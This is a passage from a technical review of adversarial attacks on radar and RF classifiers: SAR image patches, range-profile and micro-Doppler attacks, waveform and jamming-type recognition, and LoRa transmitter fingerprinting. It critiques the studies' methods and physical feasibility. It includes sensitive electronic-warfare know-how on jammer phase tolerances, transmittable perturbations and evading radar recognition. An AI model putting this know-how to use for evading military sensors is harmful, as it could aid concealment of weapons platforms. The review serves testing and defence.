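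The best of three rival patches reduced the score only to 64.0, but the comparison was unfair. Zhang and colleagues used the true labels to fit their patch to each ship's position and size but placed the rival patches at random, so many of those may have covered mostly open water. Using the true position is reasonable for a crew that wants to hide its ship, but the rival patches should have been fitted the same way. The test also lacks a control that darkens each ship evenly by the same average amount as the patch, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the pattern and how much from the ships being fainter.

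The perturbation exists only in the pixels, which makes this level 1 evidence. Zhang and colleagues write an equation in which the radar forms its image from the sum of the ship's echo and a jamming signal, but they didn't transmit or simulate such a signal. Their optimisation applies random crops, rotations and brightness changes, which don't represent a jammer's timing and phase errors.

Those errors matter much more for removing an echo than for adding one. Power always adds up to more power unless the two signals oppose each other in phase. If the jamming signal has exactly the same amplitude as the echo and misses the opposite phase by an error φ, the remaining amplitude is 2·sin(φ/2) times the original:

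| Phase error | Remaining amplitude | Change in power |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | Complete cancellation |
| 6° | 10% | −20 dB |
| 18° | 31% | −10 dB |
| 30° | 52% | −6 dB |
| 60° | 100% | None |
| 90° | 141% | +3 dB |
| 180° | 200% | +6 dB |

If the phase error is more than 60°, the jammer makes the ship brighter. With a random phase, this happens two thirds of the time, and the average power doubles.

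At 9.6 GHz, a phase error of 18° corresponds to a timing error of about 5 picoseconds, or to a movement of 0.8 mm between the jammer and the reflecting part of the ship, measured towards the radar. The jammer would have to stay within these limits for every pulse that contributes to the image, while the ship rolls and flexes. A ship also has many reflecting parts, each with its own phase, so cancelling one echo doesn't cancel the others. The jammer would also have to predict the next pulse, because the ship's echo has no processing delay and a jammer that waits for the pulse before replying will usually be late.

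The patch only darkens the ship, and partial cancellation tolerates larger errors than full cancellation does. A jamming signal with half the echo's amplitude can at best halve the echo's amplitude, and it still weakens the echo if the phase error is below about 75°. But with random phase, it would brighten the ship more often than darken it. An absorbing coating weakens the echo at its source, so it doesn't have to match the echo's phase.

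### The missing flight test

The revised version of *SAIPAS*, which dates from October 2026 or later, still states that the literature contains no validated flight test of such an attack from start to finish, though armed forces may not publish their own trials. Lemeire and colleagues report that the method behind their simulation's reflector model agrees closely with measurements of real corner reflectors. The combination of reflectors, vehicle, ground, radar and classifier remains untested in published research.

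Testers could fill much of this gap before a flight test. They could measure a vehicle fitted with reflectors in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radar signals, to find out how often the hull hides a reflector and how strongly the two interact. They could then calculate images from the measured echoes and pass them to the classifier. A flight test would need at least three passes over the same vehicle from each direction: without reflectors, with the optimised arrangement, and with equally well-aimed reflectors in random places. The classifier should have been trained on other vehicles of the same type, to avoid repeating the overlap in MSTAR.

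## Range profiles and micro-Doppler signatures

A radar that forms no image can still recognise a target from its range profile or micro-Doppler signature. Researchers have attacked these classifiers less often than SAR classifiers. The 2023 review by Gao and colleagues lists four studies of attacks on range profiles and 14 on SAR images.

### How a small turn changes a range profile

The radar transmits a pulse with a wide bandwidth B, and the matched filter compresses each echo into a peak about c/(2B) wide, where c is the speed of light. A bandwidth of 500 MHz gives a peak about 30 cm wide. Parts of the target at the same distance from the radar fall into the same range cell. *Attention-Based Recurrent Temporal Restricted Boltzmann Machine* defines the profile as the amplitude of the coherent sum of the echoes in each cell, so the echoes' relative phases affect the profile even though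 it contains no phase information.

Suppose two equally strong reflecting points, for instance on an aircraft's two wings, are 10 m apart across the line of sight and share a range cell. If their echoes start in phase and the aircraft then turns by a small angle θ (in radians), the amplitude in that cell is

2a · |cos(2πdθ/λ)|

where a is the amplitude of each echo, d the distance between the points and λ the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, the two echoes cancel after a turn of 0.043°. By then one point is only 0.75 cm further from the radar than the other, so both are still in the same cell. It takes a turn of about 1.7° to move them 30 cm apart in range. The heights of the peaks can therefore change within hundredths of a degree, while their positions change over a degree or more.

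Song and Wang, in *Multi-frame radar HRRP target recognition using MFA-Net*, name this sensitivity as the main difficulty in recognising targets from range profiles. It also makes attacks harder, because the next pulse may produce a different profile from the one used to compute the perturbation.

### Changing every cell or a few

The simplest attacks compute the gradient for every range cell and change all the cells. In the earliest of the four studies, from 2019, the classifier had to tell apart three aircraft: the Yak-42, the An-26 and the Cessna S/II. Gao and colleagues reproduce an An-26 profile that this classifier labelled a Yak-42 after such a change. *Adversarial attacks on deep-learning-based radar range profile target recognition* found that designed perturbations did more harm than random noise, and that universal perturbations transferred between models. Its profiles came from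 MSTAR data, so the targets were ground vehicles.

*Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks* (Shen, Chen and Zhong, 2026) tests a small convolutional network on 6,000 measured samples from three types of air target, using the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and a black-box transfer attack. The defence combined adversarial training with a network that cleans the input and a detector for abnormal results. It cut the attack success rate to 9.2%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and added less than 20% to processing time. The two gradient methods spread small changes over the whole profile, so the 9.2% figure is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adds one or two strong false peaks.

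A 2022 study covered in Gao and colleagues' review did add such peaks. It used differential evolution, a search that repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions, to find the cells where a change most disrupted classification. The attack assumes that a jammer injects pulses of a chosen strength into those cells. The study tested four types of network, and the attack caused an An-26 to be classified as a Cessna S/II. The review gives no success rates for this attack or the 2019 one, so we can't tell from it which misleads classifiers more often.

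Gao and colleagues consider the second approach much closer to something an attacker could transmit. To change every cell as the gradient requires, the attacker would have to raise some cells and lower others, with the right phase in each. To add a false peak, they only have to send a copy of the radar's pulse with a suitable delay. A reflector can also add a peak, but only at its own distance from the radar.

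Concentrating the change costs energy. Take a linear classifier with 256 range cells and equal weights of size 1, and suppose the attacker has to lower the score by 1:

| Cells changed | Change in each cell | Total energy of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The attack on four cells needs 64 times as much energy (18 dB more) as a change spread over the whole profile. Searching for vulnerable cells reduces the extra energy needed, because real classifiers weight some cells more than others. But the peaks will still stand out much more than a faint change to the whole profile.

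A real jammer also can't change four cells without affecting the other 252. Xing and colleagues point out that a false echo forms a sharp peak only if it preserves the phase pattern of the transmitted pulse. Distorting the copy weakens the peak and raises the noise floor across the profile, which can set off the radar's alarms. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a jammer that records short slices of each pulse and retransmits them. It describes the resulting distortion with a point spread function, the pattern that the jamming produces from a single reflecting point. A simulation of the attack should apply such a pattern to every false peak.

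Ordinary jamming may defeat the classifier even if it isn't aimed at vulnerable cells. According to *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), most methods still assume that the profile contains only the target or mild interference. A test of a jammer that aims at vulnerable cells therefore needs a control in which the same jammer puts equally strong peaks in random cells on the target.

The angle problem also applies here. A turn of a degree or two can move a reflecting point into another cell, so the vulnerable cells may soon change. Gao and colleagues note that the 2022 attack ignores this effect.

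### From an echo to a spectrogram

A part of the target that moves towards the radar at speed v raises the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ. For a propeller tip at 100 m/s and a wavelength λ of 3 cm, the shift is 6.7 kHz. The shift rises and falls as the blade turns, because the blade's speed towards the radar changes.

To make this visible, the processor takes one complex value z per pulse from the target's range cells and cuts the series into short, overlapping stretches. It multiplies each stretch by a window w that fades out at both ends, and then takes its Fourier transform:

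S(m, k) = Σₙ w(n) · z(n + mH) · exp(−j2πkn/K)

Here m is the spectrogram column (time), k is the row (frequency), H is the number of samples between the starts of neighbouring stretches, and K is the number of frequency values.

Because the stretches overlap, most altered spectrograms match no possible signal, and the mismatch is large. In the Strathclyde study described below, each stretch has 64 samples and starts 16 samples after the previous one, so every sample contributes to four columns. Each set of 16 new samples produces 128 spectrogram values, so an attacker who changes those values freely can choose eight times as many numbers as any transmitter or moving part could control. If the changes were random, converting the altered spectrogram to the closest possible signal and back would preserve only about an eighth of their power.

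No signal can produce a spectrogram with a single bright cell, because a short burst spreads over many frequencies and a pure tone lasts for many columns. Many classifiers also discard the spectrogram's phase, which makes it even harder to convert an altered spectrogram back to a signal. *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* (2023) addresses this problem for radar pulses. A tester can avoid the conversion by perturbing the signal z and recomputing the spectrogram at every step of the optimisation.

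### Two networks at Strathclyde

In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024), Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on 1,752 radar recordings of people walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking or falling. Model A was the larger network. The input was a complex spectrogram, with separate channels for the real and imaginary parts. The researchers altered the spectrograms directly, so their results are level 1 evidence.

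The researchers attacked each network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, changing no value by more than 0.1. In a separate test, they shifted each spectrogram by up to 20 columns in time and kept the worst result. They then trained new versions of both networks on adversarial examples, shifted spectrograms, or the two together.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Worst time shift |
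|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard | 86% | 0% | 76% |
| A | Adversarial examples | 79% | 20% | 58% |
| A | Shifted spectrograms | 91% | 4% | 84% |
| A | Both | 90% | 32% | 81% |
| B | Standard | 89% | 0% | 77% |
| B | Adversarial examples | 84% | 40% | 78% |
| B | Shifted spectrograms | 78% | 0% | 70% |
| B | Both | 84% | 35% | 74% |

The researchers trained the networks with added random noise as strong as the signal itself, but the networks still misclassified every attacked example. Training with noise is therefore a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples, though even that left both networks wrong on most attacked inputs.

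The time shifts can occur without an attacker, because a radar rarely starts recording at exactly the same point in a movement. Czerkawski and colleagues describe them as a few milliseconds long, with each spectrogram column lasting about 4 or 8 ms. At that rate, the 128-column input would last only half a second to a second. That is short for sitting down or drinking, so the real shifts may have been longer. Training on shifted spectrograms helped Model A but hurt Model B, perhaps because Model B, the smaller network, couldn't learn the extra variation.

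Both networks were also sensitive to shifts in frequency. When the researchers took a spectrogram of someone picking up an object and shifted it away from zero speed, both networks became very confident that the person was walking. They had apparently learned that walking means moving towards or away from the radar, so they might not recognise walking on a treadmill. A drone classifier could make a similar mistake if all the birds in its training data flew slowly and all the drones flew fast. Testers can check for this by shifting clean spectrograms before they try any attack.

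### Cadence-velocity diagrams

A cadence-velocity diagram shows how often each speed recurs. The processor takes a Fourier transform of each row of the spectrogram along the time axis and keeps only the magnitude. The vertical axis still shows speed, but the horizontal axis shows repetition rate, or cadence, instead of time. Legs that swing twice a second produce a peak at 2 Hz.

Suppose one row has the values 3, 1, 1, 1 over four time steps. The magnitudes of its Fourier transform are 6, 2, 2, 2. If the same movement happens one step later, the row becomes 1, 3, 1, 1, but the magnitudes stay the same because a delay changes only the phase. In a real recording, the magnitudes don't match exactly because a shift also brings in new data at one end and loses some at the other.

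With these diagrams as input and standard training, Model A scored 88% on clean data and 58% under attack, and Model B scored 85% and 27%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 81% for Model A and 80% for Model B, and both scored 87% on clean data. Every version scored at least 83% under the worst time shift.

Attacks also transferred less well with cadence-velocity diagrams than with spectrograms. Perturbations made on one standard network cut the other's accuracy to about 40% with spectrograms, while accuracy under transferred attacks stayed between 77% and 86% with cadence-velocity diagrams.

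The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Czerkawski and colleagues don't say whether the limit of 0.1 applied to the spectrogram or to the finished diagram. The same number could allow a much weaker attack on one than on the other. They also don't report keeping each person's recordings together when they split the data, so the networks may have been trained and tested on the same people. Discarding the phase also removes the order of events from the diagram.

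### Gestures and activities at short range

Much of the work on Doppler classifiers concerns people in rooms. Yang, Zhao and Yan (2020), in *Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, knew of no earlier study of adversarial attacks on Doppler sensors. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, attacked networks that recognise six hand gestures with a low-power radar. The input was a sequence of 50 range-Doppler frames, which show the strength of the echo at each distance and speed. None of the nine participants appeared in both the training and test sets.

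The attacker had to make the network report one chosen wrong gesture. Recordings shorter than 50 frames end in padding, copies of a typical frame that the software adds, and a second attack changed only those:

| What the attacker has | Success, changing any frame | Success, changing only padding |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 97–100% | 74–84% |
| Its architecture, and data from other people | 31–79% | 51–68% |
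| Its training data, but a different architecture | 27–35% | 28–48% |
| Neither | 18–30% | 25–41% |

The ranges cover two architectures and, for the first attack, two optimisation methods. Changing only the padding often worked better in the black-box tests, but it used much larger perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show that padding is more vulnerable. The padding-only attack failed on gestures long enough to need little or no padding.

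An attacker cannot carry out the padding attack with a reflector or transmitter, because the radar never measures the padded frames. The attacker needs direct access to the data. Designers can prevent the attack by making the network ignore padded frames, and testers should check for this vulnerability in any classifier whose inputs vary in length.

Ozbulak and colleagues did not transmit any signals, but *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes physical attacks on Wi-Fi activity recognition. These attacks jam the signals or hide a perturbation in the preamble, the opening part of each packet, which the receiver uses to estimate the channel. The preamble attack has no direct equivalent against a radar that transmits its own pulses and compares the echoes with its own record of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain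 Attacks* (2026) studies attacks made through the radar waveform, but they target an imaging system, not a classifier.

Longer-range military radar can be tested for the same weaknesses as gesture radar: sensitivity to start time, reliance on overall speed, and padding. But the success rates don't transfer, because a gesture radar observes a strong echo from a few metres away for a second or more, while an air-defence radar may get a faint echo for a fraction of that time.

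### Choices for the tester

Perturbing the processed picture is quicker than perturbing the raw echo and shows how sensitive the network is, but only a perturbation of the raw echo obeys the limits that signal processing imposes. In *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory showed how to perturb the raw echo for SAR. Using simulated images of four simple shapes, they perturbed the received signal, formed the image from it, and trained a network on the results.

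Clean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.1%. The smallest change that altered the label rose from 2.01% to 2.13% of the image's Euclidean norm, a small gain compared with the variation between training runs. But the test perturbed the finished image, while the network had been trained to resist changes to the signal. The network may have gained more protection against those changes, which the test couldn't have detected.

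**One look or a track.** Many recognisers combine several profiles, as Song and Wang's does, and *Radar HRRP Sequence Target Recognition Based on a Lightweight Spatiotemporal Fusion Network* describes another. This can help either side. Suppose a classifier labels a drone as either "drone" or "bird" in five separate looks and takes a majority vote, and that the attack succeeds or fails independently in each look:

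| Success rate per look | Success rate after the vote |
|---|---|
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 70% | 84% |

Voting protects the classifier only if the attack fails more often than it succeeds. Assuming that looks are independent also makes the first row too favorable to the defender. A reflector stays on the target, and a universal perturbation stays the same from pulse to pulse, so if either works in one look, it will probably work in the next. If all five looks always fail together, the vote changes nothing. Testers should therefore attack whole tracks with one fixed reflector arrangement or transmitted signal. They should report results separately for attacks that compute a new perturbation for every look.

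A classifier's vulnerability may depend on how long the radar can observe a target before the classifier has to decide. A rotating antenna with a 1.5° beam and 12 turns a minute illuminates a target for about 21 ms per turn. If a drone's propellers produce 200 blade flashes a second, the radar records about four of them in that time. A bird that beats its wings five times a second completes only a tenth of a beat. A classifier that has to decide at once may therefore learn to label anything without flashes a bird, so ordinary noise that hides the flashes could be enough to disguise a drone. A radar that can keep its beam on the target for a second would record about five wingbeats, enough for a cadence-velocity diagram.

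In radio tests by Flowers and colleagues, longer inputs improved accuracy on clean signals but made the network more vulnerable to strong perturbations. Observing a radar target for longer therefore doesn't necessarily make the classifier safer, so a tester should measure accuracy with and without the attack at several observation times, including the longest that the radar's operators could accept.

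## Radar waveforms and jamming types

In electronic warfare, a unit that intercepts an unknown radar signal classifies its waveform, and a radar under attack classifies the jamming it receives. In both tasks, the signal's sender benefits if the classifier is wrong. The sender can add the perturbation before transmission, so the signal and perturbation arrive aligned.

A waveform is the pattern of frequency and phase in a radar's transmission. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, list linear frequency sweeps as typical of long-range surveillance radars and SAR, and a single steady frequency as typical of obstacle-avoidance radars on drones. *LPI Radar Waveform Recognition Based on Hierarchical Classification Approach* says that listeners use the waveform to judge a radar's purpose and threat level. The owner of a missile-guidance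 radar therefore gains if a listener mistakes it for a harmless one.

*Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems* (Calatrava, Tang and Closas, 2025) distinguishes noise jamming from deception jamming. Noise jamming masks the radar's echo with noise. In deception jamming, the jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back altered copies that look like targets at false distances or speeds. *Physics-Guided Variational Causal Intervention Network for Few-Shot Radar Jamming Recognition* describes how a radar that recognises the type of jamming can choose a suitable countermeasure or change its own transmissions.

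Misclassifying the jamming type helps the jammer only if it leads the radar to choose a worse countermeasure. If a radar changes frequency in response to both narrowband noise and sweep jamming, confusing the two does no harm. A tester should therefore record the number of errors and which of them change the radar's response.

### What the matched filter does to a perturbation

A matched filter slides a copy of the transmitted pulse along the received signal, multiplies the two at each position and adds up the products. Showman (2011), in *Radar Fundamentals*, works through an example with a Barker code, a pulse of seven equal parts whose phase is either normal (+) or reversed (−):

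+ + + − − + −

When the copy lines up with the echo, every product is +1 and the sum is 7. At every other position, the sum is 0 or −1. A disturbance of the same amplitude with random signs typically adds up to √7, or about 2.6. Squaring these sums gives a power of 49 for the echo and 7 for the disturbance, so the echo gains a factor of seven, or 8.5 dB, relative to the disturbance.

For longer pulses, the gain equals the pulse's duration multiplied by its bandwidth (the time-bandwidth product), as TU Berlin's *Matched Filtering and Pulse Compression* explains. A 10-microsecond pulse with a bandwidth of 10 MHz has a product of 100, or a gain of 20 dB. With that gain, a perturbation 20 dB below the echo at the antenna is about 40 dB below the echo's peak after filtering, so its amplitude falls from 10% of the echo's to 1%.

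This applies only if the perturbation doesn't resemble the pulse. A delayed copy of the pulse gains as much as the echo does, so jammers that replay pieces of the radar's pulse need less power, according to *End-to-End Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming Countermeasure Network Under Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*.

The filter compresses the echo into a narrow peak but leaves the perturbation spread along the range profile. If the pulse has equal power at all frequencies in its band, the filter doesn't change the ratio of an in-band perturbation's total energy to the echo's. A classifier that takes the filter's whole complex output as input therefore still receives nearly all of the perturbation, while one that takes only a few cells around the peak receives very little.

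A test report must state whether the classifier reads the signal before or after the filter, and where the tester measured the perturbation-to-signal ratio. In the example, the perturbation is at −20 dB for a classifier that reads unfiltered I/Q samples and at −40 dB for one that reads the filtered peak, so a success rate measured on one doesn't apply to the other.

Listeners can't apply a matched filter to an unknown radar's signal because they don't know its pulse. This helps a radar that disguises its waveform with an adversarial perturbation. The listener's classifier receives the perturbation at −20 dB, while the radar's own matched filter reduces it to −40 dB relative to the peak.

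### Altering the time-frequency image

Deep networks have become an important method for recognising waveforms, partly because hand-designed features perform poorly with noise and changing waveform parameters, according to *Lightweight and Robust Radar Waveform Recognition Based on RepNRS-LPI-Net*. Early attacks on these networks altered the signal itself. For example, *Adversarial Deception on Deep-Learning Based Radio Waveforms Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) simulated perturbations of radar and communication signals, using a map of how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output.

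In 2023, *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples* attacked networks that take a spectrogram as a colour image. The researchers simulated three waveforms: Barker codes, linear frequency sweeps, and Costas codes, which jump between frequencies in a set order. The attacker was the radar's owner, who wanted to mislead a listener.

The first attack changed each pixel value in the signal's time-frequency image by at most 10. To help the perturbation transfer, the attack carried over part of each previous step and randomly transformed the image during optimisation. But a radar can't transmit an image, and the colours record only the signal's strength at each time and frequency, not the phase needed to rebuild it.

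Their other attack therefore kept the real and imaginary parts of the spectrogram. It computed the coloured image from them, passed it to the network, and backpropagated through the colour mapping to adjust both parts. An inverse Fourier transform then turned the adjusted spectrogram into a signal.

The researchers made perturbations on five surrogate models and tested them on four small networks meant for mobile devices:

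| Attack | Success on the surrogate itself | Average success on the other networks | Range on the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the picture | 100% | 63% | 39–84% |
| On the complex spectrogram | 80–100% | 59% | 20–67% |

These averages are hard to interpret because there were only three classes. If the classes are equally common, a network that gives every attacked signal the same label gets 66.7% wrong. Twelve of the 20 transfer rates for the picture attack are within one percentage point of that figure, so the networks were probably giving every attacked signal the same label. That would make the classifier useless, but a radar whose waveform matched that label would gain no protection.

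EfficientNet, one of the four small networks, had an error rate of at least 32% in every transfer test, even with older attacks that hardly affected the others. It may have been already inaccurate without an attack, or unusually sensitive to any disturbance. The researchers don't report its clean accuracy or a control with random noise, so the cause is unclear.

It is also uncertain how well the recovered signals work. Converting an altered spectrogram to a signal and back usually changes it, as with micro-Doppler spectrograms, and the researchers don't make clear whether they measured success on the altered spectrogram or on one recomputed from the recovered signal.

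### The Segmented Spatio-Temporal Attack

Xing and colleagues attacked networks that recognise jamming types, as a jammer might. They simulated ten types of jamming, six single and four combined, against a radar that transmits linear frequency sweeps. The nine networks took I/Q samples directly as input, and each classified at least 98% of the 1,000 test signals correctly.

At each step, the Segmented Spatio-Temporal Attack makes several copies of the signal, cuts each into three pieces at random points and shifts every piece slightly in time. It also either adds noise to each piece or rotates its phase. It then averages the gradient over these copies, which is a form of expectation over transformation.

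Using each network in turn as the surrogate gave 72 combinations of surrogate and target. The average black-box success rate was 67.0%, compared with 56.7% for the best of eight older attacks. The reported gain of 10.36% is therefore a difference in percentage points. Success also depended on the kinds of network involved:

| Surrogate | Target | Best older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
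| Convolutional | Recurrent | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional | Transformer | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Recurrent | Convolutional | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| Recurrent | Transformer | 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Transformer | Convolutional | 51.4% | 66.5% |
| Transformer | Recurrent | 60.4% | 71.2% |

When the attacker had the target network itself, the new attack succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 93% for a simpler attack without the random distortions.

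Most of the improvement in transfer may come from cutting the signal into pieces rather than from modelling its path realistically. When Xing and colleagues applied the distortions to the whole signal, average black-box success was 47.3%. Cutting the signal into three pieces raised this to 67.5% in the same series of tests. A real channel doesn't usually rotate the phase of each third of a signal by a different random angle, so the cutting probably helps mainly by making the perturbation less specific to the surrogate.

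A separate check used 256 signals selected because the new attack had already worked on them. When the adversarial signals were shifted by up to 30 samples or rotated in phase by any angle, the new attack still succeeded 100% of the time, while the success rate of older attacks fell to about 72% in some cases. The 100% result shows that successful perturbations survive these distortions, not that the attack always succeeds.

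Xing and colleagues simulated the radar, the jamming and the distortions without transmitting any signals, so this is level 2 evidence. Their simulation left out reflections from terrain and the more complex Doppler effects of fast manoeuvres, and they leave tests on radio hardware to future work. Computing one perturbation took about 0.8 seconds, while the radar's pulse lasted 20 microseconds. They concede that the computation is too slow for a jammer that must respond in real time.

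The strength of the perturbation is also hard to compare with other work. The attack could change each I and Q value by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. For a signal with a constant amplitude of 1, this limits the perturbation-to-signal power ratio to at most −23 dB. A jamming signal with gaps has less average power, so the same limit allows a higher ratio.

### Whether the signal still does its job

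A perturbation is useless to the sender if it stops the signal from serving its purpose. An altered radar pulse must still let the radar measure range, and altered deception jamming must still create false targets.

The Barker code shows what can go wrong for the radar. Suppose the owner reverses the phase of the last of its seven parts. This is a much larger change than most attacks make, but the effect is easy to calculate:

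| Transmitted pulse | Pulse the filter is matched to | Peak | Largest sum elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 7 | 1 |
| Altered | Original | 5 | 3 |
| Altered | Altered | 7 | 3 |

With the old filter, the peak loses about half its power. The radar's owner knows the new pulse, so they can match the filter to it and restore the peak. But the sidelobes, the smaller responses on either side of the peak, are still three times as high as before, which measuring only the peak's height would not show. One of them could hide a second target whose echo is 10 dB weaker than the first.

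For moving targets, a tester needs the ambiguity function, which gives the filter's output for every combination of delay and Doppler shift. *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning* (2024) describes a method for designing hard-to-detect waveforms that rewards them for resembling the background signals and for having an ambiguity function close to a chosen ideal. An attack on a waveform classifier could use a similar pair of goals. The 2023 attacks on spectrograms had no such goal, and the researchers didn't test how well the altered pulses measured range.

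In *Radar Jamming Waveform Optimization Method Based on Self-Adaption DeepFool Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Li and Zhang (2024) searched for the smallest perturbation that would change the recognised jamming type. They reported that the jamming effect remained intact in simulations. Xing and colleagues measured the effect for one type, dense false-target jamming, by passing it through a simulated matched filter. The highest peak lost 0.000 dB, and the noise floor (the average power away from the peaks) rose by 5.8 dB.

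The zero loss is surprising because even a perturbation 40 dB below a peak can change the peak's height by up to 0.09 dB. One possible explanation is that each profile was scaled to its own highest point before the comparison, which would always give a loss of zero.

The rise in the noise floor matters more, because it means that the power there nearly quadrupled. Xing and colleagues consider this acceptable for a detector with a constant false alarm rate, but they don't report running one. Such a detector estimates the noise from neighbouring range cells and raises its threshold when the noise rises, as Showman explains. Suppose a jammer creates three false targets and the radar's threshold is 13 dB above the floor:

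| False target | Height above the original floor | Height above the raised floor | Detected after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 30 dB | 24.2 dB | Yes |
| Medium | 18 dB | 12.2 dB | No |
| Weak | 16 dB | 10.2 dB | No |

The jammer has lost two of its three false targets, although the highest peak is unchanged. The same perturbation would raise the noise floor by less in a noisier receiver. The test should therefore use a realistic noise level and count the false targets that the radar detects with and without the perturbation.

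A test should also cover more than one pulse, because radars that measure speed combine many. Calatrava and colleagues note that a false target must keep a consistent phase from pulse to pulse, or its energy spreads across the frequency spectrum and the deception fails. If the jammer keeps the copied pulse consistent but adds an unrelated perturbation each time, combining 64 pulses strengthens the false target by about 18 dB relative to the perturbation. If the jammer repeats the same perturbation, it builds up along with the false target and may leave a visible pattern beside it.

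A radar can also use adversarial examples against a jammer that chooses its tactics with a neural network. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making* (2026) describes a radar that misleads the jammer by adjusting its pulse parameters, using a surrogate trained on examples of the jammer's behaviour. The method keeps every parameter within a permitted range, but that alone doesn't guarantee that the radar still works well. The researchers also measured detection under jamming, and it improved.

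## Identifying individual transmitters

Two radars of the same model can transmit the same waveform, so a waveform classifier gives them the same label. To tell them apart, a listener needs each unit's fingerprint, the small errors that its hardware leaves in the signal. Radar engineers call this task specific emitter identification. Most published attacks on fingerprinting target cheap commercial radios, which researchers can easily buy and record.

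### What a fingerprint consists of

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope*, trace these errors through the transmitter. The modulator combines the I and Q branches. If the branches differ slightly in gain or phase, the signal x becomes

x′ = μx + νx*

where x* is the signal with the sign of every Q value reversed. In a perfect modulator, μ is 1 and ν is 0. If one branch is 1% stronger than the other, ν is about 0.005, which adds an unwanted copy 46 dB below the signal. A phase error of 1° adds one 41 dB below it.

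The next stage shifts the signal up to its radio frequency, but it also lets through some of the oscillator's tone (carrier leakage) and a few stray tones. The oscillator is also slightly off its nominal frequency. An error of one part in a million at 2.4 GHz shifts the signal by 2.4 kHz. The power amplifier then distorts strong parts of the signal more than weak ones.

Some methods identify a transmitter from the start of its transmission instead of the modulated part, as Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *SATversary*. The corresponding feature in radar is the edge of the pulse, which varies between radars because their amplifiers differ in how quickly they switch on and settle.

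A classifier that has to detect features 40 dB below the signal may also be sensitive to perturbations that weak. This is probably one reason attacks on fingerprinting need so little power.

The network can also learn things that have nothing to do with the transmitter. A receiver measures the difference between its own oscillator's frequency and the transmitter's, so the same radio has a different frequency offset at another receiver. Walls add echoes, and temperature changes how the hardware behaves from day to day. If each radio's training recordings come from one place on one day, the network can use any of these differences to tell the radios apart. Its accuracy then drops when conditions change (a domain shift). *OrbID* (2025), a study of Orbcomm satellites, therefore tests how stable fingerprints are over time and how well they transfer between receivers.

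### What the attacker wants

| Aim | Whose signal the attacker changes | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one's own identity | Their own | The listener can't identify the transmitter, but the intended receiver can still use the signal |
| Cause any error | Somebody else's | The listener makes more errors than under equally strong noise |
| Pass as a chosen device | Their own | The receiver attributes the signal to that device and can read the message |

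The result also depends on which answers the defender's system can give. Chen and colleagues distinguish identification, which picks the most likely transmitter from a list, from verification, which checks whether a signal comes from the claimed transmitter. An identification system with no "unknown" answer labels every intruder as a known device, while a verification system can reject the signal.

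### Causing errors: the attacks on LoRa radios

Ma and colleagues recorded two groups of ten LoRa radios over five months in an office, with the receiver 2 m away and in clear view. They trained a convolutional network and two types of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU, on about 36,000 packets per radio. The networks used only the preamble, the eight identical frequency sweeps at the start of each packet. Their input was a spectrogram processed to remove most of the channel's effect.

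The researchers compared the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and universal perturbations. These are their results for the convolutional network when the attacker knew it completely:

| Attack | Needs the exact packet? | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Packets misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Yes | −54 dB | 87.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | −54 dB | 96.2% |
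| Universal perturbation | No | −16 dB | 83.8% |

The universal perturbation had about 6,000 times the power of the other two, but it is the only one that is plausible over the air. A universal perturbation made from recordings from August and September 2022 was still about as successful on packets from the following winter.

The 81.7% success rate comes from the test that combined unfamiliar radios, a different network (a GRU surrogate against a convolutional target) and a delayed start. Ma and colleagues say that this attacker has almost no prior knowledge, but the attacker knew the radio protocol and the exact form of the classifier's input. Half of the attacker's radios were also the same model as the ten under attack. The paper describes only one receiver, which seems to have recorded the signals for both the attacker and the target. The paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for what appears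 to be the same test.

A synchronised attacker listens to the first two sweeps, each about 1 ms long, and then needs up to another millisecond before transmitting. The perturbation therefore covers 63% to 75% of the preamble, but it still did better than the unsynchronised broadcast.

Only the clean packets travelled through the air, and the perturbation was added to the finished spectrogram in software. This skips a nonlinear step, because the processed spectrogram of two signals together isn't the sum of their separate processed spectrograms. There may be no signal an attacker could transmit to produce the same effect.

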